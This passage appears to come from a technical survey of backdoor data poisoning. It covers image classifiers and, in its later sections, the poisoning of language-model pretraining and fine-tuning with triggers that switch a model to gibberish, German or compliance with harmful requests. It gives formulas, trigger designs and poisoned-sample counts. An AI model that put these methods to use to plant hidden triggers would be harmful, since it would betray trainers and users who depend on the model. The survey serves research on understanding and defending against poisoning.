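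If clean data fill the whole space of possible inputs, certain linear classifiers have no spare capacity, because any change to the weights changes the label of some ordinary input. A more flexible classifier may still have spare capacity. Manoj and Blum consider inputs on a line whose correct label switches $j$ times between the two classes. A learner that allows up to $d$ switches has a spare capacity of at least $(d-j)/2$, rounded down, because each extra group of mislabelled inputs needs a switch at each end.

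They also show that an attacker may not need to know anything about the clean data. If a linear classifier has many more coordinates than the data use, and the classes are well separated, a randomly chosen trigger works with high probability. This fits the experiments of Chen and colleagues, whose attacker had no access to the training data and could use random noise as a trigger.

The proofs assume that there are only two classes, that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ labels all clean data perfectly, that the trigger doesn't change an image's true label, and that training finds a classifier with the fewest possible errors on the training set. Deep networks don't meet all of these assumptions, and the memorisation capacity of a large network is hard to calculate. However, large networks can fit even random labels, which suggests that they have plenty of spare capacity.

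The theorem also says how many poisoned samples are enough. To make the attack succeed with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on triggered inputs, and to limit the chance of an unlucky draw of samples to $\delta$, the attacker needs a number of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

whatever the size of the clean dataset. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. For a neural network it grows with the number of parameters, so the formula would ask for a huge number of samples where Chen and colleagues needed 57. It guarantees that an attack is possible but is a poor estimate of the cost.

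### Which triggers are easiest to learn?

Memorisation capacity tells us whether a suitable trigger exists, but not which one to choose. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* addresses that question for an attacker who shifts every poisoned image by the same vector and gives it the target label. Its main result bounds the expected loss on triggered images, $R_{\text{trig}}$, and on clean images, $R_{\text{clean}}$:

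$$R_{\text{trig}}\le\frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{\alpha}+C\left(\frac{q}{\alpha}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad R_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{1-\alpha}+C\left(\frac{q}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $R_{\text{mix}}$ is the loss on new samples from the same mixture of clean and poisoned data, $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate, and $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants that depend on the loss function. The quantity $q$ is the chance that a clean image differs from its class average, in the trigger's direction, by at least a quarter of the trigger's length. The attacker controls $q$ by choosing the trigger.

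Dividing by $\alpha$ weakens the guarantee for triggered images when the poisoning rate is very low, and dividing by $1-\alpha$ weakens the guarantee for clean images when the rate is very high. A small $q$ helps the attacker with both. The attacker can make $q$ smaller by using a longer trigger, or by choosing a trigger direction in which clean images hardly vary, because triggered images then stand apart from all the clean ones. If each class follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the best direction is the one with the least variance.

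In that case, the squared length of the trigger must also grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training samples. The paper counts an attack as successful only if its losses shrink as fast as those of an honestly trained model, and this standard gets stricter as the dataset grows. But if clean images don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction is enough. Photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, which may explain why nearly invisible triggers can work.

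In practice the trigger's magnitude still matters. In a CIFAR-10 test with a patch in the corner, the backdoor worked 87% of the time when the patch's pixel value was 15 out of 255, and 99% of the time when it was 30. The bounds also hold only if training achieves a low loss on the poisoned mixture, which depends on the network rather than the data. The analysis does not settle what happens as the poisoning rate approaches zero, the case that matters most for a large training set.

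### Why a stronger trigger can fail

A longer trigger always helps in that analysis because the attacker uses the same trigger in training and afterwards. Sometimes the attacker can choose any strength for the training images but has to use a weaker trigger later, such as a small sticker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied this case for linear classifiers. They found that the weight the model learns in the trigger's direction depends on the training strength $s$ roughly as

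$$\frac{A\,s}{B+D\,s^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $D$ are positive constants that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The weight rises with $s$ at first, peaks at $s=\sqrt{B/D}$ and then falls.

The two-weight classifier shows why. With a trigger strength of 1, the model needed a trigger weight of 6 to label the poisoned images with 95% confidence. With a strength of 10, a weight of 0.6 gives the same confidence, and the gradient on the weight becomes small once training reaches that value. If the attacker then presents a trigger of strength 1, the score is $-3+0.6=-2.4$, and the model gives the target class a probability of only 8%.

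Flynn and colleagues proved the formula for a squared-error loss and a similar peak for other common losses. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard deep network, to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the data poisoned. Averaged over 25 runs, attack success again peaked at a moderate training strength, while clean accuracy kept rising as the trigger got stronger. Triggers in low-variance directions again worked best. The proofs don't cover deep networks, but this experiment suggests the effects aren't limited to linear models.

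The formula also predicts that the peak moves to weaker triggers as the poisoning rate rises. The random-noise experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this prediction when the test photographs carry the noise at 20% opacity. With 230 poisoned samples, raising the training opacity from 10% to 20% increased success from 53.8% to 74.7%. With 577 samples, it lowered success from 85.9% to 75.0%. Chen and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this prediction, and a few success rates from one dataset aren't enough to confirm or refute it.

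### What changes when the network learns its own features

Linear classifiers use fixed features, but a deep network also learns which features to compute. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study how this affects the attacker's costs, using a model small enough to solve exactly:

$$f(x)=w^{\top}x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2+b.$$

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's component along a direction $u$, which acts as a learned feature.

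Without the squared term, poisoning tilts the linear weights by an amount proportional to $\alpha s$, the poisoning rate times the trigger strength. A triggered input is shifted by $s$ in the same direction, so the effect on its score is proportional to $\alpha s^2$. If the feature lines up with the trigger, the poison also creates a curvature $\beta$ proportional to $\alpha s^2$. The squared term multiplies this by another $s^2$, for a total effect proportional to $\alpha s^4$. To keep the effect constant as the poisoning rate falls, the attacker needs

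$$s\propto\alpha^{-1/2}\ \text{with fixed features},\qquad s\propto\alpha^{-1/4}\ \text{with learned features}.$$

An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned samples therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. Seddik and Seddik tested the attack on data drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to images of the digits 3 and 8. With 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. Because the data were simulated, this result tests their formulas more than behaviour on real photographs. They also trained a neural network with its features either frozen or free to change, and the attack needed a weaker trigger when the features were learned, at every poisoning rate they tried.

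The exact solution assumes that the feature already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. Their formulas imply, like the other two analyses, that low-variance directions are easiest for the attacker to exploit, although their text states the opposite. They also say their theory explains why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples needed to backdoor a language model barely depends on dataset size. But under their formula, a trigger of fixed strength requires a fixed poisoning rate, so the number of poisoned samples would have to grow with the dataset.

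Learning features from the poisoned data doesn't always reduce the number of poisoned samples a backdoor needs. Chen and colleagues repeated their attacks on VGG-Face, a face-recognition network already trained on clean photographs, and retrained only its last layer so that its features stayed fixed. With a faint Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, VGG-Face needed 1,154 poisoned samples to reach 92.7% success, whereas a network that learned all its features from the poisoned data reached 95.7% with 230. With random noise as the trigger, VGG-Face reached 99.9% success with only 11 samples, while the other network reached 97.4% with 115. The two networks also have different architectures, so frozen features may not be the only cause of these differences. But the noise result shows that features learned entirely from clean data can already respond strongly to a trigger, in which case the poisoned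 samples only have to connect that response to the target label.

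## Can a backdoor be planted when every label is correct?

A data-only attacker often cannot choose the labels. The trainer may gather unlabelled images and pay people to annotate them, and an annotator who sees a frog with an odd mark in the corner will still label it "frog". *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies such an attacker in active learning, where the trainer's program picks the samples it would learn most from and human annotators label them.

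Wrong labels also make poisoned samples easier to find. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, put 100 mislabelled poisoned images into the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and computed its loss on every image in the poisoned training set. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, several of them obviously mislabelled. A random 300 would include fewer than one poisoned image on average. When they repeated the check on their own correct-label attacks, they found no poisoned image with a clearly wrong label.

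In a correct-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. After training, the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes, which the model should then assign to the target class.

### Why the simplest version fails

Turner and colleagues first reproduced the mislabelled attack on CIFAR-10, using a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner as the trigger. It worked very well with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set. They then put the same pattern only on images of the target class and left the labels unchanged. With 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class, this attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten target classes. According to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), an earlier correct-label attack had to poison more than 30% of the target class to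 work at all and more than 40% to work well.

The two-weight classifier from the previous section shows the reason. Suppose the five poisoned images now have the target class's content ($c=1$), the trigger ($s=1$) and the correct label. Once the content weight $w_c$ has reached 3, the classifier gives these images the right label with 95% confidence from their content alone. Their combined upward pull on the trigger weight is then only $5\times0.047=0.24$, compared with 4.76 when the labels were wrong. The trigger weight has to exceed 3 before the trigger can override the content of an image from the other class, and the pull gets weaker as the weight grows. The model therefore barely learns the trigger, because it can classify the poisoned images almost perfectly without it.

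### Making the poisoned images harder to classify

Turner and colleagues propose weakening the evidence in the image so that the model must rely on the trigger. If the attacker could alter the five poisoned images until their content carried no information about the class ($c=0$), the pull on the trigger weight would rise from 0.24 to 2.5. If the content pointed to the wrong class ($c=-1$), the pull would be 4.76, the same as in the mislabelled attack. The alteration must mislead the network while the label still looks correct to a person who checks it.

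One way to do this is to use adversarial examples during training instead of afterwards. The attacker takes an image $x$ of the target class $t$ and a surrogate model $g$, and looks for a nearby image that the surrogate finds as hard as possible to classify correctly:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(x'),t\big).$$

The attacker then stamps the trigger on $x_{\text{adv}}$ and keeps the label $t$. Turner and colleagues mostly limited the total change to 300, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. If spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of this size would shift each value by about 5 out of 255. All the altered images they inspected at this limit still fitted their labels.

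The other way uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image $G(z)$. The attacker finds the numbers $z_1$ that best reproduce an image of the target class and the numbers $z_2$ that best reproduce an image of another class. The poisoned image is a mixture,

$$x=G\big((1-\tau)z_1+\tau z_2\big),$$

with the trigger added. Turner and colleagues used $\tau=0.2$, which moves a frog a fifth of the way towards, say, a horse.

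With 75 poisoned images, the attack based on adversarial examples succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes. Adding the trigger to otherwise unaltered images had no useful effect with fewer than 300 poisoned images. The attack did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean images, except when Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. The model then relied so heavily on the trigger that it misclassified every clean image of that class.

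To check the explanation, they tracked the loss on 300 poisoned car images during training. With the trigger present, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training. The model had learned to label these images by the trigger instead of learning to recognise the cars in them.

Making the poisoned images harder to classify helps only up to a point. A little random noise on them made the attack stronger, but heavy noise made it fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on images with hardly any content learns to use the trigger only when nothing else is visible, so the attack fails at test time, when the trigger has to override a clear picture of another class. This may also be why the GAN images, which tend to be blurry, worked less well than the adversarial examples.

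### What flips and crops do to a trigger

Those experiments used a fully visible trigger and no data augmentation. Trainers usually augment their images, and Turner and colleagues tested a common recipe for CIFAR-10, with random left-right flips, crops that shift the image by up to two pixels, and rescaled pixel values. With "frog" as the target class, augmentation made the trigger in one corner almost useless, because a flip moves the pattern to the corner on the other side and a crop can cut part of it off.

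The attacker can get around this by putting a copy of the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that flipping the image leaves the trigger unchanged. Every crop also leaves some of the pattern visible. Without augmentation, the four-corner trigger worked about as well as the one-corner trigger, and it worked better with augmentation than without. Turner and colleagues guess that augmentation makes the ordinary task harder, so the model relies more on the trigger. The comparison covers a single target class, so the size of the gain may differ for others.

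They also made the trigger fainter by raising or lowering the existing pixel values by 16, 32 or 64 out of 255, instead of replacing the pixels with black and white. The fainter triggers failed with 75 poisoned dog images but worked with 300. The final version of the attack used the faintest trigger in all four corners, along with augmentation, and required at least 300 images, or 6% of the target class. After training, the attacker could present the trigger at full strength. The full-strength trigger succeeded almost always wherever the faint one succeeded more than 20% of the time.

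For most of the study, the attacker knew the trainer's architecture and had images from the same source. Turner and colleagues also tested an attacker with less knowledge, who computed the adversarial examples on a surrogate model with a quite different architecture (VGG instead of ResNet), trained on CINIC-10, a different dataset with the same ten classes. This attack was less effective but still worked far better than putting the trigger on unaltered images. An attacker without a generative model could instead blend each image directly with a picture of another class. This was less effective than using the GAN but still better than leaving the images unaltered.

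### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

A person who looks closely at these poisoned images may still notice the same pattern in each. Some attacks avoid this by never showing the trigger during training. They build on feature collision, the method used in the fish-and-dog example, which changes the model's answer for one chosen picture. Guo and colleagues report that feature collision succeeded about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images.

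Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, extended the idea to a trigger that works on new pictures. Let $F(x)$ be the internal representation of an image in a network that the attacker knows. Let $x_t$ be an image of the target class and $x_s$ an image of the source class. The attacker solves

$$\min_{z}\ \big\|F(z)-F(T(x_s))\big\|^2\quad\text{with every pixel of }z\text{ within }\epsilon\text{ of }x_t.$$

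The result $z$ looks like the target-class image and has the correct label, but its representation inside the network resembles that of a source-class image with the trigger. To make the trigger work on unseen images and in any position, the program repeatedly draws new source images, puts the trigger in a random place on each, and pairs each one with the poisoned image whose representation is closest to its own.

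In this scenario, the trainer downloads a pretrained network, freezes its features, and trains only the last layer, which draws a boundary between the classes in feature space. The poisoned images lie among the triggered source images in that space, so a boundary that puts the poisoned images on the target side also puts many triggered images there.

Saha and colleagues tested this on pairs of ImageNet classes with 800 clean training images per class. With 100 poisoned images, the model still classified 98.2% of clean images correctly but misclassified 56.3% of source images with the trigger, compared with 57.6% when the attack used ordinary mislabelled samples and a visible trigger. With 400 poisoned images, the rates were 78.6% for the hidden trigger and 77.7% for the visible one. When the features are frozen and the attacker knows them, an attack with correct labels and a hidden trigger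 needs almost no more poisoned samples than an ordinary one.

That advantage depends on the features staying the same. In an experiment where the attacker matched representations from an earlier layer, the attack's success rate fell from 49.6% to 35.4% when the trainer retrained the last three layers instead of one. A network trained from scratch develops its own features. In those features, the poisoned image, which is a picture of the target class with faint noise, no longer resembles a triggered source image. In later tests on networks trained from scratch, the attack succeeded about 4% of the time.

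### Gradient matching

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, designed a hidden-trigger attack for networks trained from scratch. They start by writing down the attacker's problem in full. The attacker adds a small change $\delta_i$ to training image $x_i$ and wants to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(T(x)),\,t\big)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

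The expression on the right represents the trainer's honest training run, which takes all $N$ images, including the altered ones, with their correct labels $y_i$, and produces the parameters $\theta(\delta)$. The expression on the left represents the attacker's goal. $D_s$ is the set of images of the source class, $T(x)$ adds the trigger, and the loss is small when the trained model assigns the triggered image to the target class $t$. The attacker may change at most $M$ images, and no pixel by more than $\epsilon$.

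This is a two-level problem, because one optimisation contains another. Solving it exactly would mean working out how each small change to a poisoned image affects every later step of training, which is infeasible for a deep network. Souri and colleagues therefore aim for something simpler, namely that the poisoned images push the parameters in the direction the attacker wants. They define two gradients on a surrogate model:

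$$g_{\text{train}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big),\qquad g_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(T(x_k)),t\big).$$

The first is the average gradient from the $M$ poisoned images with their correct labels. The second is the average gradient that $K$ source-class images would produce if they carried the trigger and the target label. The attacker changes the poisoned images to minimise

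$$A=1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $A$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A training step of size $\eta$ against $g_{\text{train}}$ changes the attacker's loss by roughly $-\eta\,g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}$. If the gradients are aligned, each training step on the poisoned images therefore also trains the backdoor. Mislabelled images with the trigger would give the gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$, so the poisoned images have a similar effect on training without containing a wrong label or a trigger.

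Souri and colleagues made the method much stronger in two ways. They chose to poison the target-class images that had the largest gradients, since these have the most influence on training. They also retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while computing the changes, because a surrogate trained only on clean data poorly approximates a model trained on poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the basic attack succeeded 34.0% of the time. Retraining alone raised this to 59.4%, image selection alone to 63.5%, and both together to 85.3%.

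That last figure is for a ResNet-18 with 1% of the training set poisoned and pixel changes of at most 16 out of 255. Under the same conditions, the attack succeeded 72.9% of the time against MobileNetV2 and 75.2% against VGG11. In each case the surrogate had the same architecture as the trainer's model but different random starting parameters. The table gives the success rate against ResNet-18 for different numbers of poisoned images.

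| Poisoned images | Share of the training set | Share of the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.8% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.5% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 8% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.3% |

These figures are averages over randomly chosen pairs of source and target classes, and results varied widely between trials. With 500 poisoned images, most trials succeeded more than 95% of the time, so a few must have had much lower success rates. Souri and colleagues note that some classes contain large objects, which can dominate the image even when the trigger is present.

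Souri and colleagues also compared three attacks on networks trained from scratch, again with 1% of the data poisoned. Averaged over three architectures, Sleeper Agent succeeded 80.5% of the time, the attack of Saha and colleagues 4.1%, and that of Turner and colleagues 3.7%. The last figure understates how well Turner and colleagues' attack can work. To put the attacks on equal terms, Souri and colleagues limited every pixel change to 16 out of 255, which made the visible trigger nearly transparent. Turner and colleagues had succeeded with a trigger that faint, but they placed copies in four corners and did not limit the change to each pixel.

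### What correct labels cost the attacker

Most of these methods need a surrogate, and they succeed less often when its architecture differs from that of the victim's network. When Souri and colleagues computed the poisoned images on a single ResNet-18, the attack succeeded only 29.1% of the time against MobileNetV2 and 32.0% against VGG11. Using four surrogates of other architectures raised these figures to 42.4% and 55.3%. Poisoned images transferred better from VGG11 to ResNet-18 than the reverse, succeeding 57.5% of the time.

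The hidden-trigger attacks also work best for one source class at a time. Saha and colleagues trained the last layer of a 20-class classifier on data that included 400 poisoned images. The trigger succeeded on 69.3% of images when they prepared the attack for a single source class, but on only 30.7% when it had to work for every class. Triggered images from many classes are spread widely through representation space, and a few hundred poisoned images cannot cover them all. Sleeper Agent has the same restriction. It can hide its changes in images of any class, but doing so lowered its success to 41.9% with 1% of the data poisoned.

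Supplying enough poisoned samples is harder than a low poisoning rate makes it seem, because the attacker usually has to take them all from the target class. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent succeeded 44% of the time against ResNet-18 with 0.05% of the training set poisoned. That is about 500 images, more than a third of a typical ImageNet class. Anyone but a hostile data collector would find it hard to supply that many.

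The success of these attacks also depends on the trainer's ordinary choices and on how much the attacker may change each pixel. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* re-created two of the attacks in settings close to the original ones. The attack of Turner and colleagues succeeded 86% of the time with 500 poisoned images, and that of Saha and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time with 800. Flipping and cropping the training images greatly reduced both rates. Replacing the small network that Saha and colleagues had used with a ResNet-18 cut their attack's success to 18%. Limiting pixel changes to 8 out of 255 weakened every attack in the benchmark. Sleeper Agent's success fell from 85.3% to 37.3% when Souri and colleagues halved the permitted change. It was less sensitive to augmentation, and still succeeded 69.8% of the time when the trainer used mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

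The benchmark also found that the term "correct-label" can overstate how well an image matches its label. Some feature-collision images were so distorted that a picture of a cat was no longer recognisable. A person checking such an image might accept the label but would probably notice the distortion.

### How far the costs have fallen

Researchers have since extended correct-label attacks to new settings. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons some of the machine-generated images that a trainer adds to a dataset. For text, *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) uses a writing style as the trigger, so the poisoned samples contain no odd words and read like the rest of the data. Correct labels matter for text too, because an inspector can easily spot a wrong one. Kirci and Gursoy give the example of a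 tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech".

*Checkerboard* (May 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the view that correct-label backdoors are generally weaker than mislabelled ones. Its attacker needs no surrogate model and designs the trigger without looking at any data. *HalluProbe* (November 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that process both images and text, still described correct-label backdoors as generally weaker, though harder to notice.

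The idea is to find a faint pattern that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation between images. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how pixel values vary together, and $a$ is the strength of the pattern $\delta$, the paper measures how far the pattern separates triggered images from clean ones by

$$\frac{a^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

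This is large in directions where natural images hardly vary, the same directions that theory recommends for mislabelled attacks. An attacker without data cannot compute $\Sigma$, but neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness. The paper builds this into a simple model, in which the best brightness pattern $g$, with values between $-1$ and 1, maximises

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

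where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are any positive numbers. Each term is largest when every pixel is at $-1$ or 1 and has the opposite sign to its neighbours above, below and to either side. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves this everywhere at once. The attacker adds the pattern to randomly chosen images of the target class, for example by raising half of the pixel values by 10 out of 255 and lowering the others by 10.

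The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The trigger had to work on images from every class except the target, and it was equally strong in training and in use. CelebA-8 contains images of faces, and IN-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the training set | Share of the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.7% |
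| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image was enough for a 74.4% attack success rate. Models trained on clean data assigned at most 5.2% of images with the trigger to the target class, so nearly all of the effect comes from the poisoning rather than from the trigger acting as an ordinary adversarial example.

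This result differs from the finding that a trigger on unaltered, correctly labelled images hardly works, probably because this trigger is easier to learn. In the two-weight classifier, a trigger that is three times as strong gets three times the gradient at the start of training and then counts three times as much in the score. A checkerboard is faint to a person but very strong compared with how much natural images vary in that direction, so the network can learn it before it learns to recognise the content. Other patterns of the same strength did much worse on CIFAR-10. Random noise succeeded 0.6% of the time, and a checkerboard with squares of 2 by 2 pixels succeeded 33.9% of the time.

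The theory behind the pattern is incomplete, however. The same formula, applied to the real covariance of CIFAR-10 with no restriction on colour, produced a pattern that succeeded only 10.2% of the time. Success rose to 93.5% when the pattern had to be the same in all three colour channels, a requirement that the formula does not explain.

Older correct-label attacks work less well with so few samples. With 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and the same limit on pixel changes, none had a success rate above about 10%, and the attacks of Turner and colleagues and of Souri and colleagues (Sleeper Agent) stayed below 1%. With 500 images and each attack's own published settings, five of the nine older attacks passed 90%, while Turner and colleagues' attack reached 23.1% and Sleeper Agent reached 61.3%. The Sleeper Agent figure comes from one pair of classes, which may explain why it is lower than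 the 85.3% that Souri and colleagues reported.

So the surrogate and the restriction to one source class are no longer necessary, and on small images the attacker can succeed with fewer than the 75 samples that the mislabelled corner pattern needed. Mislabelled attacks now need fewer samples too, with Feng and colleagues reporting five images or fewer. High-resolution images still require many poisoned samples. On IN-100, reducing the number of poisoned images from 520 to 460 lowered success from 83.8% to 59.2%. Transformers, a newer type of network, were also harder to attack. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, success was 50.2% against one transformer and 35.8% against another, and with 100 it rose to 76.1% and 53.6%.

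The trainer's preprocessing can still defeat the attack. On CIFAR-10, a moderate blur reduced success to 0.7%, as did JPEG compression at quality 85, a common setting for web images. An attacker who expects this can use squares of 2 by 2 pixels and poison 100 images instead of 20. Success was then 70.8% under the same blur and 47.5% under the same compression, and doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised both figures above 98%.

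The checkerboard, like other faint patterns that cover the whole image, probably works only on digital files. Sleeper Agent's trigger is a small coloured patch that an attacker could in principle print and stick on an object, although Souri and colleagues tested it only digitally. An attacker who wants to use such a patch, keep every label correct and keep the trigger out of the training data still needs a good surrogate model and hundreds of poisoned samples.

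## How many poisoned samples does an attack need?

The attacks described so far used anything from five mislabelled images to several hundred correctly labelled ones, but nearly all of these counts come from datasets of a fixed size, so a trainer can't tell from them whether collecting more clean data would help. If success depends on the proportion of samples that are poisoned, the attacker needs more poisoned samples to attack a larger dataset, but if it depends only on their number, a larger dataset gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because it draws on more sources that strangers can post to.

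Suppose that 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, are just enough to backdoor a language model trained on 6 billion tokens. They contain 420,000 tokens, so the poisoning rate is 0.007%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the same rate requires

$$\frac{0.00007\times 260\times 10^{9}}{1{,}680}\approx 10{,}800\ \text{documents}.$$

If only the number of poisoned documents matters, 250 are still enough, and the poisoning rate falls to 0.00016%. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages to place 250 documents, but more than 8 million to place 10,800.

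### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended as the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. For each of these eight setups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

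The attack aimed to make the model output gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 on average by the end of training, well above the threshold of 50 for success. This backdoor therefore needs between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

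That comparison changes the model and the dataset together. A larger model might learn from fewer examples, which could hide a real dilution effect. The extra runs with the two smaller models help to separate the effects of model size and dataset size, because the amount of clean text varied fourfold while each model stayed the same size. The attack worked about equally well in those runs.

### How the poison is spread through training

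Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions, from its halfway point. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates on models trained on the same number of poisoned samples, whatever the poisoning rate.

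The model needed more poisoned samples in total when they made up 50% of each poisoned batch than when they made up 10%. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. With 1,024 samples in a batch, 1,000 poisoned samples are spread over about two batches at a density of 50%, but about ten at 10%. An outside attacker gets the more effective arrangement without extra effort, because shuffling spreads the poisoned samples thinly. For example, 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens average about one per billion tokens.

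In another test, three versions of Pythia trained on batches of only poisoned samples after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. All three learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches, so the amount of earlier clean training had little effect. Four batches contain about 4,100 samples, far more than 250, so the number needed in one setup does not reliably predict the number needed in another.

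Training on clean data after the poisoning matters more. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, how quickly it weakened the backdoor depended on how the poisoned samples were arranged. One backdoor weakened sooner than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They compared only three arrangements and did not draw a general rule.

### Fine-tuning on harmful requests

The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $N_p$ is the poison count:

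$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-\left(0.86^{N_p}\right)}.$$

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Because the count grows so slowly, Souly and colleagues call it "near-constant". They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through the company's public service, behaved similarly. The switch to German required between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to succeed more than 80% of the time in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. The learning rate had a larger effect than the size of the dataset. Reducing the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the required number of poisoned samples from 20 to 90.

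The order of the samples also mattered in fine-tuning. With the poison at the start, the clean samples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. With the poison at the end, the attack worked with at least 100 poisoned samples, but it failed when the trainer gradually reduced the learning rate, as many trainers do. Twenty samples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not after a long run of harmless samples, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. So clean data can affect how many poisoned samples an attack needs when the poison arrives in one block. The attack was most reliable when the poison was mixed in randomly, and a data-only attacker usually faces a shuffled dataset.

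For every poisoned sample, each dataset in the experiment also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Only the number of unrelated, harmless samples increased a hundredfold. The experiment therefore did not test whether a trainer could weaken the backdoor by adding many more refusals.

### Image datasets and the choice of samples

Four years earlier, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* had found that a small number of poisoned samples could backdoor models that match images to captions. With 300 poisoned images among 3 million, the backdoor succeeded about half the time. The success rate stayed almost constant when the size of the dataset changed.

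Its results for targeted poisoning are less consistent. Three poisoned images out of 3 million changed the model's answer for a chosen picture 40% of the time, while 15 out of 15 million, the same proportion, did so only 20% of the time. The two datasets contain different kinds of photographs, which may account for some of the difference, but the result does not fit the idea that an attack needs the same number of poisoned samples regardless of dataset size.

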